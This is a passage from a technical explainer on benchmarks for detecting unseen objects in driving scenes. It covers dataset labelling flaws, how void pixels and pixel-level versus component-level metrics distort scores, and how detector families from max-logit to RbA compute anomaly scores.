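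Model-generated first labels carry a similar risk, because annotators may leave plausible errors uncorrected. For *DriveOSS*, the network Mask4Former supplied the first labels for known classes. Annotators corrected them by hand, using the camera images as a guide, and at least one other person checked every sequence. The benchmark also evaluates a version of Mask4Former, which could benefit if annotators left many of the first labels unchanged. The results show no sign of this. Of the four LiDAR-only networks, that version agreed least with the final labels on scenes without unseen objects, scoring about 35 out of 100 against 58 for the best. The comparison is indirect because the evaluated version was trained on different data from the one that made the first labels.

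### Known mistakes

Chan and colleagues point out that Lost and Found labels children as anomalies but not other people. Its makers were collecting road hazards, and it was reasonable to include children among them. The label, like the one for bicycles, became a mistake when other researchers used the dataset to test for objects outside the Cityscapes classes. Later benchmarks removed the affected images, but results on the original test set still include them.

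Some labels in BDD-Anomaly are wrong under any definition of an unseen object. Chan and colleagues show images in which annotators marked familiar objects as trains or bicycles. The dataset treats these two classes as unseen, so a detector that correctly ignores a mislabeled object is penalized for missing it.

CODA's annotators accepted an object if it might block the vehicle or if it was novel. A traffic cone can therefore qualify even if the network was trained on many of them. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* considers this acceptable for open-set segmentation, a related task in which unknown objects may already appear in the training images, but not for a test of unseen objects. STU argues that open-set methods depend on encountering unknown objects in the void regions of training images and may not handle objects that were absent from those images. A high score on CODA could therefore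 partly reflect earlier exposure to the objects.

Huang and colleagues examined the annotations of each dataset and found further problems:

- In Lost and Found, the area labelled as free road is a four-sided shape that does not follow the real edges of the drivable surface. The outline of the recording car has also drifted from its true position. A network trained on these labels could learn the errors along with the road.
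- RoadAnomaly, the 60-image web collection that preceded RoadAnomaly21, covers seven main categories of object but gives them all a single label. Huang and colleagues recommend it only as a supplementary test.
- RoadObstacle21 also has only one label for its 31 object types. Its file names are supposed to indicate the order of related images, but in some series the order is wrong or reversed, which matters to anyone testing a detector on sequences.

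STU gives each unseen object its own identity throughout a sequence, but it merges all the known classes into "inlier". Its labels therefore cannot be used to check whether a network mistook a pedestrian for a pole in a scene that also contains an unseen object. DriveOSS allows this check because it keeps the 19 known classes separate in such scenes.

### How void changes the scores

Void pixels do not count in the score, so a false alarm on them does not lower it. The table shows how much of each dataset is void, based on figures from Chan and colleagues. The last column is the share of scored pixels that lie on unseen objects or obstacles.

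| Dataset | Pixels scored | Pixels left out | Objects' share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| BDD-Anomaly | 82.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 81.4% | 18.6% | 0.28% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 39.2% | 60.8% | 0.31% |
| Lost and Found, test | 15.4% | 84.6% | 0.78% |

The third and last rows use recordings from the same collection. Fishyscapes relabelled its selection to count buildings, cars and sky as ordinary pixels, while the original labels cover only the obstacles and the free road. A detector that wrongly flags a shop window therefore loses points on Fishyscapes but not on the original Lost and Found.

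In RoadObstacle21, only about 39% of the pixels count. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 1% of the road and 10% of everything else. Its false alarm rate on the benchmark is 1%. If the whole image counted, the rate would be

$$\frac{0.3908 \times 1\% + 0.6080 \times 10\%}{0.3908 + 0.6080} \approx 6.5\%$$

Both figures come from the same detector. The 1% figure is more useful for a vehicle that reacts only to alarms on the road ahead, because an alarm on a rooftop would not make it brake. But 6.5% is more informative about how well the detector tells unseen objects from known ones.

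Excluding void pixels from scoring also makes obstacles a larger share of the pixels that remain. They fill 0.12% of all pixels in both RoadObstacle21 and the Lost and Found test set, but 0.31% of scored pixels in RoadObstacle21 and 0.78% in Lost and Found. If a detector flagged pixels at random, about 3 in 1,000 of the scored pixels it flagged would be obstacles on RoadObstacle21 and about 8 in 1,000 on Lost and Found, so equal scores on the two datasets do not mean equal performance.

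RoadAnomaly21 marks only 4% of its pixels as void and excludes them from scoring, so nearly every false alarm counts. But the excluded pixels include the ambiguous ones, which are probably also the hardest for a detector.

### Labelling obstacles instead

The main response to these labelling problems is to label a patch of ground by whether the vehicle can drive over it, regardless of what is lying there. Chan and colleagues added their obstacle track partly for this reason. Annotators don't need the list of known classes, and they give a van and a rickshaw in the lane the same label. The label also stays valid when developers add classes to the training set, whereas "unseen" becomes wrong once the network has learned the object. It is also more relevant to driving, because a vehicle needs a clear road.

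Under the obstacle definition, a detector can score highly by flagging anything on the asphalt. Such a detector would be valuable in a vehicle, but its score would be weak evidence that the network can recognise objects unlike those it was trained on.

RoadObstacle21 also excludes everything beside the road from scoring. A deer on the verge is labeled void until it steps onto the asphalt, so a detector gets no credit for noticing it early. The benchmark uses a road outline that a person drew, but a vehicle has to find the edges of the road itself, and an error there could hide an obstacle or create a false one.

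The definition still leaves annotators to judge where the drivable area ends and whether something on it is an object or part of the surface. Chan and colleagues count unusual patches of road as drivable, but note that cracks, leaves, gravel and wet asphalt can trigger false alarms. Their rule also makes every enclosed object an obstacle, even one that a car could safely drive over. Bogdoll and colleagues report that Lost and Found does distinguish hazards from non-hazards, with a separate category for "random non-hazards".

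*DriveOSS* combines the two definitions by labelling objects according to both class and location. This rule covers some roadside hazards, but it still depends on the class list and adds a location boundary. A wheeled bin at the kerb is an outlier that a detector must find, but the same bin on the far side of the sidewalk does not count in the score.

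## How is a detector of unseen objects scored?

A detector of unseen objects usually gives each pixel in an image an *anomaly score*, which should be high on unseen objects and low everywhere else. The scale is arbitrary, so a score of 3 may be high for one detector and low for another. A developer picks a threshold $\delta$, and the detector flags every pixel that scores above it.

Some measures describe how well the scores separate pixels on unseen objects from other pixels across all possible thresholds, while others describe the alarms at one chosen threshold. A detector can do well on one sort and badly on the other.

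### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

At a given threshold, every scored pixel falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are flagged pixels on unseen objects, and false negatives (FN) are object pixels that the detector missed. False positives (FP) are ordinary pixels that it flagged by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are ordinary pixels that it left alone. Three ratios follow from these counts:

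$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that lie on an unseen object. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of unseen-object pixels that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary pixels that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pixel raises recall but also the false positive rate.

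Benchmarks combine these ratios into three common measures:

- AuPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, $\int \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall})$. Many papers call it average precision (AP).
- AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, $\int \text{recall}\; d(\text{FPR})$. It equals the probability that a random object pixel scores higher than a random ordinary pixel.
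- FPR95 is the lowest false positive rate at which recall reaches at least 95%.

In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of all test images before computing these measures, instead of averaging over images. One threshold then has to work for the whole test set. A detector whose scores are higher on wet roads than on dry ones loses points even if it ranks the pixels within each image correctly.

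### When unseen objects are rare

In RoadObstacle21, an average of 0.12% of pixels belong to obstacles and 39.08% to scored road. At those shares, a 1920 by 1080 image would contain about 2,490 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. A detector with 95% recall flags about 2,360 of the obstacle pixels. The table shows how many road pixels it also flags.

| FPR95 | Road pixels flagged by mistake | Precision |
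|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 650 | 78% |
| 1% | 8,100 | 23% |
| 16.6% | 134,500 | 1.7% |

The top and bottom values are real results from the survey. The lowest FPR95 in its RoadObstacle21 ranking is 0.08%, while a baseline that uses only the softmax probability scores 16.6%. Even at an FPR95 of 1%, more than three quarters of the flagged pixels would be road.

AUROC barely reflects this problem because it uses the false positive rate, which divides the false alarms by the huge number of road pixels. If FPR95 is 1%, recall is at least 95% along the remaining 99% of the curve, so AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The gap between AUROC and AuPRC can be wider still in LiDAR data. A scan in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* typically has around 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen lie on unseen objects. The best baseline there has an AUROC of 87% but an AuPRC of only 5%.

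AuPRC depends on the objects' share of the scored pixels, so it also varies with the dataset. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 23% on RoadObstacle21 but 94% on RoadAnomaly21, where the objects are much larger. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50% on any dataset, but an AuPRC equal to the objects' share. *Bounded AUKS* (2026), which proposes another measure for anomaly detection, cites earlier evidence that varying anomaly rates can substantially inflate both AuPRC and F1, a combination of precision and recall.

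The choice of scored region can matter even more. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on Lost and Found in the standard way, which ignores everything off the road, and then on the full frame. The detector's AuPRC fell from 87.46% to 0.20%, and its FPR95 rose from 1.81% to 70.49%. The full-frame test treats everything off the road as ordinary, so it counts an alarm on an unfamiliar roadside object as false, but such objects could hardly explain a false-positive rate of 70%.

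### Is AuPRC the right choice?

Both Chan and colleagues and the survey prefer AuPRC because unseen objects are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that AuPRC is better whenever one class is rare. They show how the two measures are related:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right] \qquad \text{AuPRC} = 1 - P(\text{ordinary}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

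Here $t$ runs over the scores of the object pixels, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over them. AUROC weights all false alarms equally. AuPRC divides by the share of all pixels that score above $t$. This share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms with high scores lower AuPRC more than those with low scores.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a detector ranks ten pixels and places the two that lie on an obstacle second and tenth. It could improve by swapping the obstacle pixel in second place with the road pixel in first, or the one in tenth with the road pixel in ninth.

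| Ranking | AuPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 44% |
| After the swap at the top | 60% | 50% |
| After the swap at the bottom | 36% | 50% |

A vehicle is most likely to miss the obstacle pixels with the lowest scores. McDermott and colleagues argue that when a miss is worse than a false alarm, a measure should favour corrections at low scores, whereas AuPRC favours corrections at high scores. This is a good reason to report FPR95 as well, as SegmentMeIfYouCan does, because FPR95 depends on the object pixels with low scores. It is a weaker reason to return to AUROC, since a detector with an AUROC of 94% can still have a precision of 23%.

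McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, AuPRC favours improvements in groups where positive cases are common over groups where they are rare. They were concerned with fairness between groups of people, but images differ in a similar way, since object pixels are common in an image of a cow close to the camera and rare in an image of a distant crate.

### Why pixel scores favour large objects

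All the measures described so far give every pixel the same weight, so an object counts in proportion to its area. The 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, so the largest counts about 4,300 times as much as the smallest.

If all 327 test images measured 1920 by 1080 pixels, they would contain about 814,000 obstacle pixels. A detector with 95% recall misses 5% of them, or about 40,700. If 100 of the obstacles covered 400 pixels each, the detector could miss all 100 and still reach 95% recall.

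One remedy is to score each object and average the results. *AD4AD* uses per-region overlap, which measures how well the prediction covers each labelled region and gives all regions equal weight. SegmentMeIfYouCan instead counts *components*, or connected patches of pixels.

### Counting components

Chan and colleagues compute their component scores in six steps:

1. They apply a threshold to the score map and group flagged pixels that touch, including diagonally, into predicted components.
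2. They delete predicted components smaller than 50 pixels in the obstacle track and 500 pixels in the anomaly track.
3. For each labelled component, they compute an adjusted overlap with the prediction, called sIoU.
4. For each predicted component, they compute the share of its pixels that lie on labelled objects. This is its precision, or positive predictive value (PPV).
5. They choose an overlap threshold $\tau$. A labelled component counts as found if its sIoU is above $\tau$ and as missed otherwise. A predicted component counts as a false alarm if its PPV is $\tau$ or less.
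6. They compute F1 from these counts and average it over eleven values of $\tau$, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

The F1 score at each value of $\tau$ is

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

where TP, FN and FP now count components rather than pixels. If a detector found 300 of the 388 obstacles, missed 88 and raised 100 false alarms, its F1 would be 600 / 788, or 76%. The result does not depend on how large the missed obstacles or the false alarms were.

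The sIoU in step 3 is a variant of intersection over union (IoU), the standard measure of overlap. IoU divides the area that a prediction and an object share by the total area that they cover together. For a labelled component $k$, let $P$ be all the predicted components that touch it, and let $A$ be the pixels of all other labelled components. Then

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap P|}{|(k \cup P) \setminus A|}$$

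sIoU differs from IoU only in that it removes $A$ from the denominator. Chan and colleagues show the effect with two drawings of the same predicted rectangle. In one, a single object fills half of the rectangle, and both IoU and sIoU are 0.50. In the other, two objects separated by a thin gap fill almost the whole rectangle. IoU is still 0.50 for each object because it counts the half covering the other object as an error, but sIoU is 0.99 because it excludes that half.

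A prediction of 2,000 pixels that covers two objects of 995 pixels each and a 10-pixel gap between them reproduces the second drawing. For either object, IoU is 995 / 2,000, or about 0.50. sIoU leaves the other object's 995 pixels out of the denominator, which gives 995 / 1,005, or about 0.99.

Chan and colleagues chose this adjustment because knowing which areas to avoid matters more for driving than knowing how many objects are in them. For the same reason, the score does not penalise a prediction that splits one object into several pieces.

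Component scores give small and large objects equal weight, but small objects have more trouble meeting the overlap requirement. If a detector outlined the smallest obstacle one pixel too far out on each side, the outline could cover 40 pixels instead of 18, giving an sIoU and a PPV of 0.45. The obstacle would then count as missed, and the prediction as a false alarm, at seven of the eleven values of $\tau$.

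In practice, step 2 would already have deleted the prediction, because it removes anything under 50 pixels. Chan and colleagues say they based the size limits on the smallest labelled components. But these cover only 18 pixels in the obstacle track and 122 in the anomaly track, so the filter would delete even a perfect outline of either. The filter also removes a lot of noise. Without it, the mean F1 of the best detector in the original RoadObstacle21 results drops from 54.2 to 30.3. The filter is optional, and developers can submit masks they have cleaned up another way.

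All these measures treat each image separately. For video, Rai and colleagues add a measure of whether predictions stay consistent from frame to frame.

### Counting separate objects

A flock of sheep that forms one connected patch counts as a single component. *OoDIS* labels each animal separately, which raises the count in RoadAnomaly21 from 262 components to 739 objects. It argues that a vehicle needs this detail to track objects and anticipate how the scene will change.

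The main measure in OoDIS is *instance average precision*, which shares the abbreviation AP with the pixel measure but scores whole objects. Each prediction is an outline with a confidence score, and it counts as correct if the outline's IoU with a labelled object reaches a required level. Varying the minimum confidence produces a precision-recall curve over objects, and the area under this curve is the score at that IoU level. OoDIS averages the scores at ten levels, from 50% to 95%, and also reports AP50, the score at the 50% level alone.

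A false alarm lowers instance average precision only if its confidence is higher than that of some correct prediction. A detector can therefore add many low-confidence guesses with little effect on its score. To reveal this, OoDIS also reports the average number of predictions per frame. Its average recall measure counts how many objects the detector finds with only its 1, 10 or 100 most confident predictions.

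STU uses two measures for objects in LiDAR scans. A prediction matches an object if their IoU is above 50%, and the segmentation quality (SQ) is the average IoU of the matched pairs. *Panoptic quality* (PQ) and *unknown quality* (UQ) multiply it by different factors:

$$PQ = SQ \times \frac{TP}{TP + \frac{1}{2}FP + \frac{1}{2}FN} \qquad UQ = SQ \times \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Only the formula for PQ includes false alarms. One STU baseline has a UQ of 21.7% but a PQ of 1.8%. Calculating from the published figures gives about 89 false alarms for every object it found. UQ is useful for checking what a detector can find at all, but PQ is more relevant to a vehicle that has to act on the alarms.

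| Measure | Do false alarms lower it? | Does merging two objects lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | Yes | No |
| Instance average precision | Yes, unless every correct prediction has higher confidence | Yes |
| Average recall | Only by taking up places among the most confident predictions | Yes |
| Panoptic quality | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown quality | No | Yes |

In the example with two 995-pixel objects, the merged prediction has an IoU just under 0.50 with each. Under PQ, it would match neither object, so the detector would get two misses and a false alarm. Under SegmentMeIfYouCan's scoring, both objects would count as found.

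### Choosing the threshold

AuPRC, AUROC and FPR95 require no choice of threshold, but a vehicle has to decide whether to brake. Mean F1 does depend on the threshold. By default, Chan and colleagues use the one that gives the best F1 over pixels:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}(\delta) \cdot \text{recall}(\delta)}{\text{precision}(\delta) + \text{recall}(\delta)}$$

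The precision and recall in this formula come from the test labels. A deployed vehicle has no labels for the road ahead, so its developers must fix the threshold beforehand. AD4AD also picks the threshold that maximises F1 on the test set, which is a common practice. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of methods for brain scans, warns that thresholds chosen this way produce optimistic upper bounds on performance.

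Chan and colleagues checked their default threshold, $\delta^*$, by trying others on six detectors per track. Mean F1 at $\delta^*$ was at most 4.1 points below each detector's best value, which shows that the best threshold for pixels is also a good one for components. The comparison does not measure how much a detector would lose with a threshold chosen before the test, because both thresholds rely on the test labels.

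Developers could instead choose the threshold on separate validation images. But the 30 extra labelled images for RoadObstacle21 contain only 45 obstacles, and Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on them because they do not represent the variety of the test set. A threshold that suits those few roads may be too low or too high for others.

Some detectors avoid the choice of threshold. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) divides the image into segments and estimates how well each one fits a collection of obstacles and a collection of road surfaces. It flags a segment if the obstacle collection fits better, so the threshold on the ratio of the two likelihoods is fixed at 1 before the test. This threshold ignores how rare obstacles are and leads to too many alarms, which the researchers accept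 for the sake of safety. The detector in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) assigns labels from an open vocabulary and produces a mask directly, without a threshold on an anomaly score.

### How FPR95 can reach 100%

On the cleaned version of Lost and Found, the survey lists the likelihood-ratio detector with an FPR95 of 100%, the worst possible value. The same detector has the highest mean F1 in the table, 72.6.

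This happens because the detector relies on the Segment Anything Model, a general network that outlines objects and surfaces, and some small obstacles never get a segment of their own. The detector treats them as road by default, which Shoeb and colleagues report is the case for more than 5% of the obstacles. Reaching 95% recall therefore requires a threshold so low that the detector flags these obstacles too, along with all the road that has the same lowest score, and the false positive rate jumps to 100%. At its normal setting, the detector misses those obstacles but outlines most of the others well and raises few false alarms, so its component score is high.

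FPR95 can jump suddenly. Suppose a detector gives 6% of obstacle pixels the lowest possible score and separates the other 94% perfectly from the road. Its FPR95 is 100%. If the share were 4%, its FPR95 would be 0%, although the two detectors are almost equally good. Reporting the false positive rate at 90% recall as well, as *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* does, would show how similar they are, since both would score 0%.

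An FPR95 near 100% therefore means that a detector can barely pick out some of the obstacle pixels, but it doesn't measure how well the detector handles the rest. On the 30 validation images for RoadObstacle21, a detector that compares the road with an artificially repainted version has an FPR95 of 98.9% and a mean F1 of 61.6, less than a point below the best. In STU, a detector with an FPR95 of 100% has a panoptic quality of only 2.7%, so it also does badly on whole objects.

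## How do detectors flag objects they were never trained to recognise?

Most detectors start from a segmentation network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes and give every pixel an anomaly score. Some look for low confidence, disagreement between repeated predictions, or features unlike those in the training data. Others redraw the scene and compare it with the photograph, are trained on stand-ins for unknown objects, or look for regions that match none of the known classes.

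### Low confidence

The detectors that require the least computation use only the raw scores the network already computes. In the earlier three-class example, a chair had raw scores of 4 for car, 2 for person and 1 for road. A clearly visible car might get 8, 2 and 1, and a pixel on the boundary between a car and the road might get 8, 1 and 8. The table shows four common anomaly scores for these pixels.

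| Anomaly score | Formula | Chair (4, 2, 1) | Clear car (8, 2, 1) | Car–road boundary (8, 1, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | $1 - \max_i p_i$ | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Max logit | $-\max_i z_i$ | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| Energy | $-\ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$ | −4.17 | −8.00 | −8.69 |

All four anomaly scores are correctly higher for the chair than for the clear car, but they differ on the boundary pixel, which has high raw scores for two known classes. Softmax splits the probability between those classes, so max softmax and entropy give the pixel a higher anomaly score than the chair. A threshold low enough to catch the chair would also flag the outlines of ordinary cars. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown*, Chan and colleagues give uncertain object boundaries as one reason why image classification methods transfer poorly to segmentation.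 Max logit and energy avoid the problem here because a single high raw score is enough to keep a pixel's anomaly score low.

Max logit and energy also keep the information that softmax discards. If all the chair's raw scores were 10 points lower, its max logit score would rise from −4 to 6 and its energy score from −4.17 to 5.83. In practice, the advantage depends on the dataset. When Shoeb and colleagues compared max logit with entropy on one network, max logit had a much higher AuPRC on the cleaned Lost and Found (60% against 37%) but no advantage on RoadObstacle21.

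ODIN, a refinement of max softmax, divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. It also changes every pixel of the input image slightly, in the direction that raises the probability of the top class. This change tends to raise confidence more for known objects than for unseen ones, which widens the gap between them.

None of these scores helps when the network is confidently wrong. If the chair had a raw score of 9 for car, it would appear more ordinary than the real car on all four.

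### Disagreement between predictions

A network's prediction for a pixel can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous there, as at a blurred edge, or because the network was trained on too few similar examples. Researchers call these *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. An unseen object should raise epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy of the prediction reflects both. To separate them, a detector can run several versions of the network on the same image and measure how much they disagree.

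Monte Carlo dropout produces several versions of a network by training only one. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it afterwards, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so every pass over the image uses a slightly different network. *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti and Gal, 2018) adapted the technique to DeepLab-v3+, a widely used segmentation network. Dropout after every layer made training too slow, so Mukhoti and Gal used only four dropout layers in the middle of the network, each with a dropout rate of one half.

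The anomaly score is the *mutual information*. With $T$ passes, class probabilities $p^{(t)}$ on pass $t$, their average $\bar{p}$ and entropy $H$, it is

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H\left(p^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose two passes both give a pixel 50% for car and 50% for person. The average is also 50/50, both terms are 0.69, and the score is 0. If one pass gives 99% for car and the other 99% for person, the average is still 50/50, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so the score is 0.64. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) makes the same point, that mutual information ignores uncertainty on which all passes agree. (The formula as printed in SegmentMeIfYouCan adds the average entropy instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake.)

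An *ensemble* uses the same score but replaces the random passes with several networks that have the same architecture, each trained from different random initial weights.

Disagreement is a poor signal if all the versions make the same mistake, which is plausible because they learned from the same images. They may also disagree about things that are not objects, such as an unfamiliar road surface. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, the ensemble did worse than max softmax on both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Monte Carlo dropout did much worse on the obstacle track, but it ran on an older and less accurate network, which may account for some of the gap.

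### Distance from known features

Before a segmentation network computes raw scores, it converts each part of the image into a long list of numbers, called *features* or an *embedding*. Patches of the same class, such as road or car, usually have similar features. A detector can record where the known classes lie in this feature space and flag anything far from all of them, even if the network labelled it with high confidence.

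The Mahalanobis distance treats each known class as one bell-shaped cloud of points. For a pixel with features $h$, and for class means $\mu_k$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_k$ estimated from the training images, the anomaly score is

$$s(h) = \min_k \; (h - \mu_k)^{\mathsf{T}} \, \Sigma_k^{-1} \, (h - \mu_k)$$

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much a class normally varies. Suppose cars have a variance of 4 in one feature and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A pixel 4 units from the average car in only the first feature scores 16 / 4 = 4, but a pixel 4 units away in only the second scores 16 / 1 = 16. Because the score is the minimum over $k$, a pixel scores high only if it is far from every class.

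A single cloud of features may fit a varied class such as "building" badly. Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about how a class's features are distributed. They compare a pixel's features directly with stored features from the training images, which takes a lot of computation for whole street scenes. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, calculated that they would need more than 10,000 searches per image for each layer of the network, so they used only one layer.

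They also developed a cheaper alternative, *learned embedding density*, which trains a small additional model to estimate how common any set of features is. The model is a normalizing flow, a reversible function $g$ that maps features $z$ to a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of the original features is then

$$\log p(z) = \log p(g(z)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial z} \right|$$

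where the last term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z$. The anomaly score is $-\log p(z)$. The flow summarises the training features in its own weights, so the detector does not have to store them. Blum and colleagues also combined several layers by taking the lowest score, after adjusting for the typical score in each layer, so that a pixel counts as unseen only if its features are rare in every layer.

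Features can also be rare because a familiar thing looks different. Chan and colleagues warn that Mahalanobis distance and embedding density may detect domain shift rather than unseen objects. A rare but known object, such as an unusual truck, can also have a low density.

Their more basic objection is that density depends on how the data is encoded. Suppose a detector uses a single feature and replaces each value with its percentile among the training values. If the values are all different, no information is lost, but the training data is now spread evenly from 0 to 100, so no value in that range is rarer than another. A similar transformation exists for data with many features. Whether an object has low density therefore depends on the encoding, and a segmentation network learns its encoding to tell known classes apart, not to make unseen objects stand out.

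PixOOD, a newer method in this family, takes its features from DINOv2, a large pretrained model, instead of a network trained only on street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues explain that PixOOD builds a separate two-dimensional map for each known class and learns a boundary on each map between known and unseen, without any examples of unknown objects.

### Redrawing the scene

Reconstruction methods rely on the idea that a generative network can redraw familiar things better than unfamiliar ones. *Image resynthesis* has three steps:

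1. The segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. A generative network paints a new street image from the labels alone.
3. A discrepancy network compares the painting with the photograph and the labels, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

If the segmentation network labels a chair as a car, the generator paints a car in its place, and the discrepancy network should detect the difference. The method can catch confident mistakes, which confidence scores miss. It needs no examples of unseen objects. Developers swap some class labels, let the generator paint the wrong things, and train the discrepancy network to find the swapped regions.

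The image regenerated from the predicted labels never matches the photograph exactly. The label "car" doesn't specify colour or model, so a regenerated car will differ from the real one too. The discrepancy network has to learn which differences indicate an unknown object, and Chan and colleagues consider this the limiting step, especially in complex street scenes.

*SynBoost* also gives the discrepancy network two confidence measures for each pixel. One is the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The other is 1 minus the gap between the two highest probabilities, which would be 0.27 for the chair and 0.006 for the clear car. Shoeb and colleagues list SynBoost among the methods that use no stand-in unknowns, but Chan and colleagues say its discrepancy network trains on the void regions of Cityscapes.

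*Road inpainting* redraws only the road surface, sliding a window across it, erasing each patch and filling it in from the surroundings. This replaces a crate with plain asphalt, and a discrepancy network scores the difference between the original and the redrawn image. The method requires the location of the road, and a manhole cover or a patch of new asphalt could cause a false alarm because inpainting from the surroundings would not reproduce it.

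JSRNet trains a reconstruction module only on the appearance of the road. DaCUP, its successor, allows for several kinds of road appearance and uses inpainting to filter out false alarms. If inpainting can redraw a flagged region from its surroundings, DaCUP treats the region as part of the road.

### Training on stand-in unknowns

A more direct approach is to train the network on examples of things outside its class list. The *void classifier* adds a twentieth class for the void regions already in Cityscapes and uses the probability of that class as the anomaly score. Blum and colleagues also tried training the network to have high entropy on void regions, but a separate class worked better on all their datasets. They also trained a network to predict a distribution over the class probabilities that is narrow for known classes and flat for void. Losses of this kind often made training unstable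 or kept it from converging.

Void regions show a limited range of things, mostly street lights, trailers and other objects found on ordinary German streets. *Outlier exposure* instead uses material from another image collection to stand in for unknown objects. The collection is usually COCO or ADE20K, which show everyday scenes with outlined objects. Developers either cut objects out of these images and paste them into street scenes, or use the images whole.

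*Maximized Entropy* uses COCO images that contain none of the Cityscapes classes. It starts from a finished segmentation network and briefly retrains it with a loss that has one term for street images and one for the stand-ins:

$$L = (1 - \lambda) \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{street}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{stand-in}}\left[-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right]$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, $n$ is the number of known classes, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The street term is the usual training loss, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the right label. The stand-in term is lowest when all classes are equally likely. For the chair's probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, the stand-in term would be (0.17 + 2.17 + 3.17) / 3 = 1.84, compared with 1.10 for an even split. Training therefore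 moves the network towards the even split that would mean "none of these". The anomaly score is the entropy, as in the low-confidence family, but here the network has been trained to produce high entropy on stand-in objects.

This training can also raise the entropy of ordinary objects. Chan and colleagues therefore add a *meta classifier*, a simple statistical model that uses the shape, position and softmax probabilities of each flagged region to discard likely false alarms. At one low threshold on Lost and Found, it reduced false alarms from 8,068 to 290 but increased missed objects from 191 to 308.

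Other methods train a different score:

- *PEBAL* trains the network to give stand-ins high energy, which means low raw scores for every class. It also adds an "abstain" option, so the network can decline to choose a known class.
- *DenseHybrid* combines a classifier that separates street pixels from stand-ins with an estimate of how common the pixel's features are among known classes. A pixel scores high if it resembles the stand-ins and its features are rare.

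Stand-ins are only a sample of what might appear on a road, and Shoeb and colleagues note that little research has examined how the choice of stand-ins affects the results. They also ask whether objects of a kind used in training can still count as out-of-distribution. For example, COCO has an elephant class, and elephants also appear in RoadAnomaly21. A network trained on COCO elephants may therefore be tested on a kind of animal it has already seen, even if the elephants were not labelled as such in training.

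### Regions that every class rejects

The methods so far mostly judge pixels one at a time, so their alarms can be fragmented. Mask2Former, a newer segmentation network, first divides the image into regions and then classifies each region as a whole. It does this with a fixed number of *queries*, often 100, which are learned vectors that each search the image for one kind of region. For every query $i$, the network produces two things:

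- a mask $m_i$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the region
- a set of probabilities $p_i$ for the known classes, plus one for "none of them"

The score of class $k$ at a pixel adds up the contributions of all $N$ queries:

$$q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k) \, m_i$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores do not have to add up to 1 at each pixel. All of them can be low, either because no mask covers the pixel or because the masks that do cover it belong to no known class. *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", turns this into an anomaly score:

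$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh(q_k)$$

The tanh function caps each class's contribution at 1, so with $K$ known classes the score lies between $-K$ and 0. Values near 0 mean that the pixel scores low for every known class.

Suppose a query covers a car with a mask value of 0.95 and gives "car" a probability of 98%. The class score is 0.93, and RbA is −0.73. Another query covers a chair with a mask value of 0.9 but gives only 10% to "car", 5% to "person" and the rest to "none of them". RbA is then −0.13, much closer to 0. At the boundary between the car and the road, the two masks might each have a value of 0.5, with 98% for their own class. RbA is −0.91 there, even lower than inside the car. RbA therefore gives low anomaly scores to boundaries that an entropy detector would flag. *RbA* reports fewer false alarms at boundaries and in ambiguous background regions.

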